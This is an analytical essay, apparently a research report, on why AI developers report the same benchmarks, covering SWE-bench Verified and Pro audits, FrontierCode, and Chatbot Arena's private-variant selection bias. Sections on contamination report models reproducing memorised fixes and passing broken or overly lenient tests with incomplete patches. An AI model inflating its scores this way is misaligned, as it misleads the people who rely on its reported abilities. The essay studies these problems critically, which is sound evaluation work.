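Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, such as funders and governments. DARPA chose the problems for its speech-recognition competitions in the 1980s, and researchers took part because money was scarce, though one complained that it was like being back in first grade. Regulators could have a similar influence now. The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. If officials come to expect particular tests, developers will report results on them whether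 or not they think the tests are good.

Under mimetic pressure, an organisation that is unsure what to do imitates one that seems successful. A new company that doesn't know which scores customers care about can report the same benchmarks as OpenAI. Unlike a developer in a cascade, it doesn't have to believe that OpenAI chose the best tests, and may only want to look like a serious competitor.

Normative pressure comes from shared professional training. Engineers who studied at the same universities, read the same papers and worked at the same companies are likely to have similar ideas about which tests a report should include. Those ideas may well be right, but companies that hire from the same small group don't form their opinions independently.

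The best figures on how concentrated the choice of tests became are for research papers. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined 43,140 uses of datasets in machine learning papers. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of these uses. The researchers also measured how unevenly papers on the same task used the available datasets. If $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, $n$ the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ the average number of uses, their measure, the Gini coefficient, is

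$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, which is what five datasets with 12, 3, 3, 1 and 1 uses would give. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, though the rise was less clear in language research. In a separate collection of papers, *DataFinder* (2023) found that nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a dataset recorded from a moving car.

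Many papers also used datasets created for another purpose. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers used a dataset made for that task. Koch and colleagues suggest that researchers gain credibility by competing on a famous dataset even when a less famous one would suit their problem better. Success then attracts more users to the dataset, and the institutions behind it become more influential.

They also give innocent reasons for concentration. A large dataset can be very expensive to make, and some require medical records or driving logs that few institutions have. Researchers must also study a test closely to find out whether it is good, and they can't do that for hundreds of tests at once. The figures show that a few institutions had a great deal of influence over what researchers measured, but not that their datasets were worse than the neglected ones.

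Companies have since gained influence over the tests. In Baack and colleagues' collection, industry accounted for 49.3% of author affiliations on benchmarks published in 2025, and universities accounted for 33%. Industry's share was 64.5% for the benchmarks that Western developers named.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) list recognition, downloads, citations and public trust as rewards for leading on a famous test. They argue that measurement quality alone can't explain the authority of benchmarks, because companies have kept promoting their scores even as researchers have documented more faults. But they acknowledge that the field lacks a better alternative, which would also explain why companies keep promoting the scores. One of their main examples, OpenAI's initially secret funding of the mathematics test FrontierMath, is more relevant to whether readers can trust a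 result than to why rivals report the same test.

More broadly, they argue that benchmarking can do harm even if each person involved acts defensibly. A reviewer reasonably asks for results on a well-known test, a researcher supplies them, and a company advertises its good score. A researcher with a better but unfamiliar test then finds it harder to get attention, although nobody intended that.

Prestige and money can attract people to a test that turns out to have little practical use. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Orr and Kang report that more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, drawn by the prize and by a dataset of 100 million ratings. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work.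 By then the company was also streaming films and could see what customers watched, so predicting their ratings mattered less. The leaderboard measured the accuracy of the predictions well, but the number of competitors was poor evidence of how useful those predictions would be to Netflix.

### When everyone builds the same kind of model

Shared tests can also push developers toward the same methods, which makes their later agreement weaker evidence that a benchmark is good. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this process through interviews and publication records. When a researcher needs a record score to publish in a leading venue, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method. After a neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin in 2012, research on neural networks grew rapidly while work on other methods stagnated.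 An Apple scientist told them that adding data and computing power guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

Benchmarks were only part of the reason the field narrowed to neural networks. Neural networks could also make better use of graphics chips and very large datasets than other methods could, and they produced much better results. Koch and Peterson accept that this narrowing brought remarkable progress, and their history of DARPA's competitions shows that a test can be informative even when researchers use it because a funder requires it. In 1987 a statistical speech-recognition system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and the next year, with five more teams taking part, it won decisively. Counting correctly transcribed words was a crude measure, but it settled a question that researchers had argued about for years.

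The narrowing does matter when an outsider uses developers' agreement to judge a test. If every developer builds similar models, a test that happens to suit those models will seem satisfactory to all of them. Somebody with a very different system might have noticed the bias, but few such people remain. Unlike the developers in the cascade example, who copied each other's choices, these developers might examine a test separately and still make the same mistake. Multiplying the odds as if their verdicts were independent would again exaggerate the evidence.

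### What developers use in private

One way to find out whether companies value a test as a measurement is to see whether they use it privately. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four then working in industry and one at a university. The industry participants said that the evaluations behind their companies' decisions used internal methods instead of published benchmarks. These methods included attempts to provoke bad behaviour, logs of product use, and user complaints.

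One industry participant saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score on a published safety benchmark, except that a company could say its product was fine. He thought companies often developed and publicised such tests "as a part of PR campaign". Another worried that the tests gave developers a false sense of safety. The participants often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they wrote, and only one of the five regularly updated his.

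Five interviews are too few to establish what the industry does. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional contacts and social media, and people with complaints may have been more eager to talk. The interviews were about safety, where experts often disagree about the right answer, so they provide little evidence about tests of coding or mathematics.

Even if the participants' experience is typical, the fact that companies don't use a published test internally doesn't prove that the test is bad. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know how its own customers will use it, which a public test can't measure. Car makers likewise publish official fuel-economy figures but use other tests to design their engines. But if companies don't use the published tests themselves, that weakens the argument that we can trust those tests because companies with so much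 money at stake would surely report the measures they rely on.

### When agreement does indicate knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller asked a similar question about scientists in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013). Scientists might agree because they know something, or because they share a bias or an opponent. Miller argued that agreement is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he proposed three conditions for judging when it is. The people who agree should mean the same thing and share standards of evidence. Several kinds of evidence should appear to support their conclusion. The group should also be socially diverse, which makes a shared bias or interest a less likely explanation.

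Developers often fail the first condition. The LiveCodeBench paper presents its set of programming problems as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used the benchmark presented it as related to coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agent abilities. xAI first called it a coding test and later put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba sometimes filed it under "text". These companies agree that LiveCodeBench scores are worth publishing, but not on what the scores are evidence of. Marketing staff rather than engineers may have chosen some of the labels, but these are the labels that readers see.

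GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was written partly for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't easily check. In 2025 it became the most popular test among Western developers, who usually used it to measure knowledge or reasoning. It may work well for that purpose too, but this needs separate evidence.

The second condition requires evidence other than the agreement itself. Suppose a coding test ranks models in the same order on newly written problems, an audit finds few faulty items, and programmers save more time with the higher-scoring models. Good measurement is then a plausible explanation for why developers report the test. If the only evidence is that they all report it, any of the other explanations could account for it.

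Diversity is harder to judge. In Baack and colleagues' ranking, AIME 2025 came third among both Western and Chinese developers, and SWE-bench Verified came fifth among both. MMMU, a test with questions about images, came second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones. Agreement across the two groups is somewhat better evidence than agreement within one, since they have different customers and governments. But Chinese and American companies compete for some of the same users and can read each other's announcements the day they appear. They also share an interest in tests on which AI models are improving quickly. Agreement would be more convincing if it included customers, academic researchers and companies with little to gain from a high score.

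### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they imply about when developers take up a test, when they drop it, and what happens to their scores.

| Why developers agree | Adoption | Abandonment | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test measures well | Follows evidence that the test is sound, even among developers who do badly on it | Follows evidence of faults or saturation | Gains carry over to new items and similar tests |
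| They copy each other | Follows a few early users, with little checking | Sudden, after convincing public criticism | Depends on whether the early users chose well |
| They need to match rivals | Speeds up once enough rivals report the test | Late and close together, even if everyone knows the faults | Useful for comparison, though the test may be mediocre |
| The test brings prestige | Follows publicity, and comes first from developers who do well | When the test stops attracting attention or flattering the developer | Gains are larger on famous tests than on obscure ones of the same ability |

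Some events fit nearly every row of the table. When a test is saturated, for example, neither an engineer interested in measurement nor a marketing department has much reason to keep it, so its abandonment reveals little about why developers used it. We learn more when developers drop a test that still separates their models, or keep one after someone has found serious faults in it.

Humanity's Last Exam is a case of the second kind. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam in model announcements came after this criticism. They conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity.

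Continued adoption on this scale counts against a simple cascade, which a credible public criticism should have broken. It is consistent with both the need to match rivals and the pursuit of prestige. But it is weaker evidence against good measurement than it looks. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so if 29% of those answers were wrong, the errors would affect about 5% of all questions. A developer could reasonably think that the rest still provided a useful comparison. The exam was also released only in January 2025. At a steady rate, nearly half of the year's mentions would have come after the criticism, and the share would normally be higher because a new test takes some months to spread. Measuring the effect of the criticism would require comparing the exam with similar new tests that had not been criticized.

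The timing of adoption can mislead in the same way. If five companies start reporting a test within a month of each other, they may be matching rivals, or they may have read the same convincing study of its quality. We could tell which from their internal discussions, but companies rarely publish those. It would also help to know which companies adopted the test despite trailing on it. A company that only wants publicity has little reason to do that voluntarily, although it may feel obliged to once its rivals have all reported their scores.

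Scores are easier for outsiders to check. If developers are improving a real ability, a model that gains ten points on a famous coding test should also do better on an unfamiliar test of similar programming work. The second gain may not be ten points, because one test may be harder than the other, but it should be close to what other models' results predict. If models repeatedly fall short of that prediction, developers have probably been training for the famous test. They may still have chosen that test for its quality, so a shortfall would be evidence of pressure on the scores now, but much weaker evidence about why they adopted the test.

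## Why did developers adopt and then abandon the standard coding benchmark?

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, allows these explanations to be compared over most of one test's life. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard part of release reports. In February 2026, OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, it withdrew that recommendation.

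### How a SWE-bench item works

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. One item comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone had reported that Django searched its database even when there was no username to look up. A programmer fixed this by adding two lines that stop the search if the username or password is missing.

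The model receives the original report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change, or patch. It doesn't see the tests used to grade the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds of test. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

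Developers had good reasons to want such a benchmark, because the tasks were real, a computer could mark them, and the best agents solved only 20% of them in August 2024.

The tests were flawed because programmers had written them to check one particular fix, not every possible one. In one item from the scikit-learn project, the bug report describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the model's code must produce a warning that the setting is out of date, using wording the programmers agreed on later in a discussion the model can't see.

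### What the 2024 screening added

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 Python programmers to remove items like this. Three programmers separately rated each of 1,699 items for unclear instructions and unfair tests. OpenAI discarded any item in which at least one of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, including as many of the longer tasks as it could.

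OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original items and 33.2% of the new set. Easier tasks could have caused part of the increase, so OpenAI also compared scores on items of similar difficulty. Those scores rose too, as expected if the screening had removed impossible items.

OpenAI was tracking how well its models could act on their own, as part of its internal rules for severe risks, and a test that underestimated this ability could hide a danger. The screening also doubled the published score of OpenAI's own model, so better measurement served both its scientific and commercial interests.

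Other companies soon followed. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine Verified scores that Anthropic reported between October 2024 and February 2026, from 22% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.42% for Opus 4.6. Outside benchmark scores had also become a routine part of how buyers chose a model, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

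### OpenAI's case against its own benchmark

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

It selected 138 items, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

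- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a detail that the instructions didn't mention. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One item describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

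The 59.4% figure applies only to the items OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are one of the most likely reasons for such failures, so the figure probably overstates how common they are in the whole benchmark.

The audit found about 82 faulty items. If $r$ is the share of faulty items among the 362 that nobody audited, the share in the whole benchmark is

$$\frac{82+362\,r}{500}$$

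If none of the unaudited items are faulty, 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. If a tenth of them are, the total is 23.6%. It reaches 59.4% only if the unaudited items are as faulty as the audited ones, which is unlikely because o3 could usually pass their tests. Some of them probably are faulty, though, because a model can pass an overly lenient test with a bad patch, and an audit of failures won't detect that.

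OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each item and 15 turns to find out what three other models had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problem statements. Given part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 wrote out the missing-username check from the Django fix. Gemini produced another fix from the item's ID alone. This is convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI presented examples rather than a count, so it's unclear how much memorization had raised any model's score.

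GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting named `edit_only`, which wasn't in the instructions, so a programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

Later scores add to the suspicion. A comparison by R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, which means it failed about 23 items. If OpenAI's audit was right, Mythos 5 must have passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized the answers, or become very good at predicting what a project's programmers would want. The engineers may also have wrongly judged some items unfair.

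Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the same comparison, so the test still separated models months after OpenAI stopped using it. Saturation therefore can't fully explain OpenAI's decision.

### The replacement had the same problem

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI recommended Pro in February because its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix for a Pro task.

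This was a weak basis for a recommendation. OpenAI had just found that tests taken from a project's history often reject good patches, and Pro's tests came from the same kind of source. The February post gives no evidence that Pro's tests were fairer.

The best score on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of the tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

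The filter covered every public task, so this percentage describes the whole set. The comparable figure for Verified is the 16.4% that OpenAI confirmed, not 59.4%. OpenAI searched Pro more thoroughly, so Pro may not be worse, but the audits give no reason to think it was better in this respect.

Some of Pro's faults lower scores and others raise them. The engineers named overly lenient tests, which an incomplete patch can pass, as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

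OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and didn't name another replacement. It asked instead for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models.

### Who gained from the timing?

OpenAI published the audit on 8 July 2026. The same day, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that the new model scored 64.7% on Pro, ahead of 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a day later. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) for that model's top version, Sol, and for Anthropic's Fable 5.

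| Coding test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.6% | 80% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 80 | 77.2 |

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) suggests in *GPT-5.6* that Fable 5's large lead on Pro may help explain why OpenAI criticised the test the day before. That seems plausible, because OpenAI presumably knew its own score by then, and readers who had just learned that 30% of the tasks were broken would care less about a 15-point deficit.

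However, the audit itself can't have been a reaction to Grok, because five engineers could hardly have reviewed each of 286 tasks in a day. OpenAI had also been behind on Pro for months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports April scores of 64.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for its Mythos Preview. OpenAI still published GPT-5.5's lower score that month. It also published GPT-5.6's score, which trailed too, the day after disowning the test, although the announcement's text discusses the three coding results on which Sol led.

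The broken tasks might account for Fable 5's lead over Sol. Fable 5 passed about 113 more tasks than Sol, fewer than the number of broken ones. OpenAI could have checked this by comparing the two models on the sound tasks alone. Outsiders can't easily do this because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark.

The February decision had a similar commercial background. Anthropic held the top score on Verified with 81.42%, slightly above the record that OpenAI quoted. On Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that spring by 57.7% to 53.4%. OpenAI therefore switched from a test where it trailed to one where it briefly led. Its evidence against Verified was still good, and anyone can check its examples because the items are public.

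### Who kept reporting the tests?

Anthropic led on both tests and kept using both. It included Pro alongside Verified in its Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025, three months before OpenAI recommended Pro, and still reported both for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Other companies also kept reporting Verified. At least two developers did so in the five release reports from March and April 2026 that Wang and colleagues examined, after OpenAI had said it no longer did.

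Anthropic and OpenAI both published benchmark scores knowing that their models might have memorised some of the problems. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 report that its own checks had flagged some problems in Verified and Pro as possibly memorised. OpenAI attached a similar warning to GPT-5.5's Pro score in April.

Developers who need to match their rivals would be expected to publish footnoted scores, which let readers compare models while the company admits that the comparison is flawed. Commercial interest also fits who left, since OpenAI abandoned both tests while it was behind, and the company that was ahead stayed. But commercial interest alone doesn't explain why OpenAI paid for two large audits, or why it kept reporting Pro for months while it was losing. Most likely, OpenAI wanted sound measurements, partly for its own safety decisions, and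 found it easier to act on a test's flaws when it had little to lose.

OpenAI also took 18 months to stop recommending the test after warning, in its original 2024 announcement, that models had likely seen the items in training. Some of that delay was hard to avoid. A test that rejects good patches does little visible harm when models rarely write them, and OpenAI says newer models have made such faults much easier to find. The February contamination check used models to question other models, which would also have been harder in 2024. But none of this justifies recommending Pro before auditing its tests.

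In both cases, a competitor took the initiative. OpenAI could pay engineers, had many failed attempts to study and had a reason to care about the answer. Few organisations that don't sell a model have all three advantages, although Auto Benchmark Audit has shown that outsiders can now do some of this work with an AI agent.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Employers have always wanted more from programmers than code that passes tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent called Devin, cite experiments by the research organisation METR in which models with high SWE-bench scores often wrote patches that a project's maintainers would reject. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project. Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode, launched in June 2026, grades patches by whether maintainers would merge them.

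*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion, called a blocker, scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, including those for style and readability.

The grading avoids some of SWE-bench's problems. If a good patch uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the test to fit it. The graders also run the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on faulty code hasn't detected the fault.

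One task asks the model to send all of a program's warnings through a new shared function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The user would see the same message, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A test of the program's output would not have caught this flaw. A less strict maintainer might have accepted the patch, though, so the score partly reflects one person's standards.

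Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a second copy of a fault when the instructions mention only the first. This is close to what OpenAI considered a defect in SWE-bench, since the model loses points for not doing something nobody asked for. Cognition argues that a good programmer could infer these requirements from the instructions and the code. Whether a criterion is demanding or unfair therefore depends on what a grader thinks a programmer should notice.

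| Model | Developer | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44.2% | 17.7% |

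Cognition's own model, SWE-2, is in this table. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1. Six weeks later, the company published a new version on which SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, which is some evidence that Cognition didn't design the new version to favor its own model. The fall doesn't seem to reflect special preparation for the old version either, because SWE-2 scored about six points higher than Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, on both versions.

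Cognition also has commercial ties to the two companies at the top. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) presents Cognition as a satisfied customer. In OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, Cognition's research head, Silas Alberti, who helped create FrontierCode, praises the new model. These ties alone do not suggest that Cognition favours either company over the other.

Anthropic was quick to adopt FrontierCode. When the benchmark appeared, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 led on the 50 hardest tasks with 13.4%, against 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* cited the benchmark that month, while OpenAI left it out of its GPT-5.6 announcement in July. In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. Because Anthropic was ahead from the start, its early adoption fits both explanations.

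Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination, though it offers to run the evaluation for any model's developer. Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but they apply the figure to all grading mistakes in one place and only to bad patches that pass in another. Without access to the tasks, outsiders can't determine which is correct or audit FrontierCode as OpenAI audited the two SWE-bench sets.

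## How do selective disclosure and funding affect published results?

Cognition ranks its own model on a coding test that it wrote and that outsiders can't inspect. Many organisations that publish AI test results have a similar conflict of interest, but that alone doesn't make a result wrong. Claims of interest, opportunity and distortion need different evidence. An interest exists if someone gains from a particular result. An opportunity exists if a specific arrangement, such as private access to the questions, would let that party influence the result unnoticed. Showing distortion requires evidence that a published result misled people. Critics and operators of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard have argued about all three in unusual detail.

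### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. They later formed a company, which renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. There is no answer key for developers to memorise.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also used to rank players in sports. It gives each AI model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

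$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Suppose model A wins three-quarters of its battles with B, and B wins two-thirds of its battles with C. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results. They imply that A would beat C in six of seven battles, even if the two have never been compared. With hundreds of models, a computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, where the gap between two scores is

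$$s_i-s_j=400\log_{10}\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}$$

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51%.

The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how the model performs. That assumption fails if a developer can collect several scores and keep the best.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. A developer sees the scores in private, releases one model and withdraws the rest. Even if all the models are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest score will usually go to a model that was lucky.

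Let $s$ be the variants' true score, $\sigma$ the standard error of each measured score $\hat{s}_k$, and $N$ the number of variants. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best measured score is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat{s}_1,\dots,\hat{s}_N)\big]=s+c_N\,\sigma$$

Here $c_N$ is the average of the largest value in $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27, so the best score among 27 equally good variants is, on average, about two standard errors too high.

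The expected gain from 27 variants is roughly 22 Arena points with 1,000 votes per variant, and roughly 13 with 3,000. After 1,000 votes, an average model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point corresponds to about seven Arena points, so $\sigma$ is about 11 points.

A gain of 22 points adds only about three percentage points to a model's win rate against an equal opponent, but leading models are often within 22 points of each other. Suppose one developer's 27 variants are all ten points worse than a rival's only entry. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring variant would still appear 12 points ahead on average.

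Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best measured score will be about $c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the average variant. On average, a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of this lead is real. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 11, the best of 27 variants will lead by about 31 points, and about half of that lead would remain in a new round of voting. Choosing the top-scoring variant therefore gives the developer a better model by voters' standards, but also an inflated score.

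### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 public models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million Arena battles. They also collected 5,800 battles from Arena between January and March 2025 to look for models under private labels. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google over the three months, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate image leaderboard.

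The team came from Cohere, its research arm Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford, the University of Waterloo, MIT, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Cohere sells language models that compete on the leaderboard, and the Allen Institute also makes models that Arena ranks. Singh and colleagues disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in surprisingly few battles. Their interest is a reason to check the size of the effects they claim, though it doesn't refute their findings.

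The weakest part of the paper is its estimate of how much private testing raises scores. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations and depend on how much the simulated variants differ.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small experiment on Chatbot Arena. The same Cohere model, submitted twice under different labels, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The first gap is entirely due to chance, since both entries were the same model. The second probably includes a real difference, because the gap is about twice its standard error.

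Private testing also gives developers data, because each battle sends a real user's prompt to the models involved. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, took part in more than 3.3% on any day. Developers also collect more data by testing more variants. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

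Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
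| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell slightly. The models had become better at answering the kinds of prompts Arena users write. Repeated prompts may have helped a little, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But OpenAI already has an enormous number of prompts from ChatGPT users, so Arena's data may be less useful to OpenAI than it was to Cohere.

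Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones, a modest difference that Singh and colleagues emphasise. A bigger problem is that a retired model keeps a score it earned on an older mix of prompts. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

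### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. The table compares its main objections with the evidence.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Well. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for the same case |
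| Identical models got different scores | Their margins of error overlap | True, but a developer that keeps the higher score benefits from that error |
| Large developers got preferential treatment | Any developer can test models if there is capacity. Cohere tested nine in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI | Partly. At least four of the nine were part of the study, and the comparison leaves out Meta |
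| Arena didn't state its policy | It published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 | Partly. Only after the criticism did Arena promise to state explicitly that developers may test several variants |
| Open models get under 9% of the data | The correct figure is 40.9%, because the critics left out open-weight models | The two sides nearly agree. Singh and colleagues count the groups separately, and their shares add up to 38.6% |
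| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | Well. The two usually rank models alike, but a model trained on Arena data might gain less with human voters |

Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer good answers. This is a reasonable way to run a popular website, but it also gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

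Arena first responded publicly that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so nobody can report just the highest score from testing. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) objects that a developer with dozens of variants can still release whichever one scored highest. Willison wants a footnote for each top model that gives the number of variants its developer tested and all their scores. Readers could then estimate the bias.

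Arena argues in its fuller reply that helping developers find their best model is good, and that any bias fades as new votes arrive. Both points are fair, but the bias is largest at launch, when the score gets the most attention. It may also fade slowly. If Arena pools private and public votes, a 22-point error from 1,000 private votes would still be about seven points after 2,000 public votes.

Singh and colleagues have shown that private testing can inflate scores, and some inflation is almost certain when a developer picks the highest of many noisy scores. Nobody has published the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so the size of the effect on Meta's results is unknown.

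### What Arena changed

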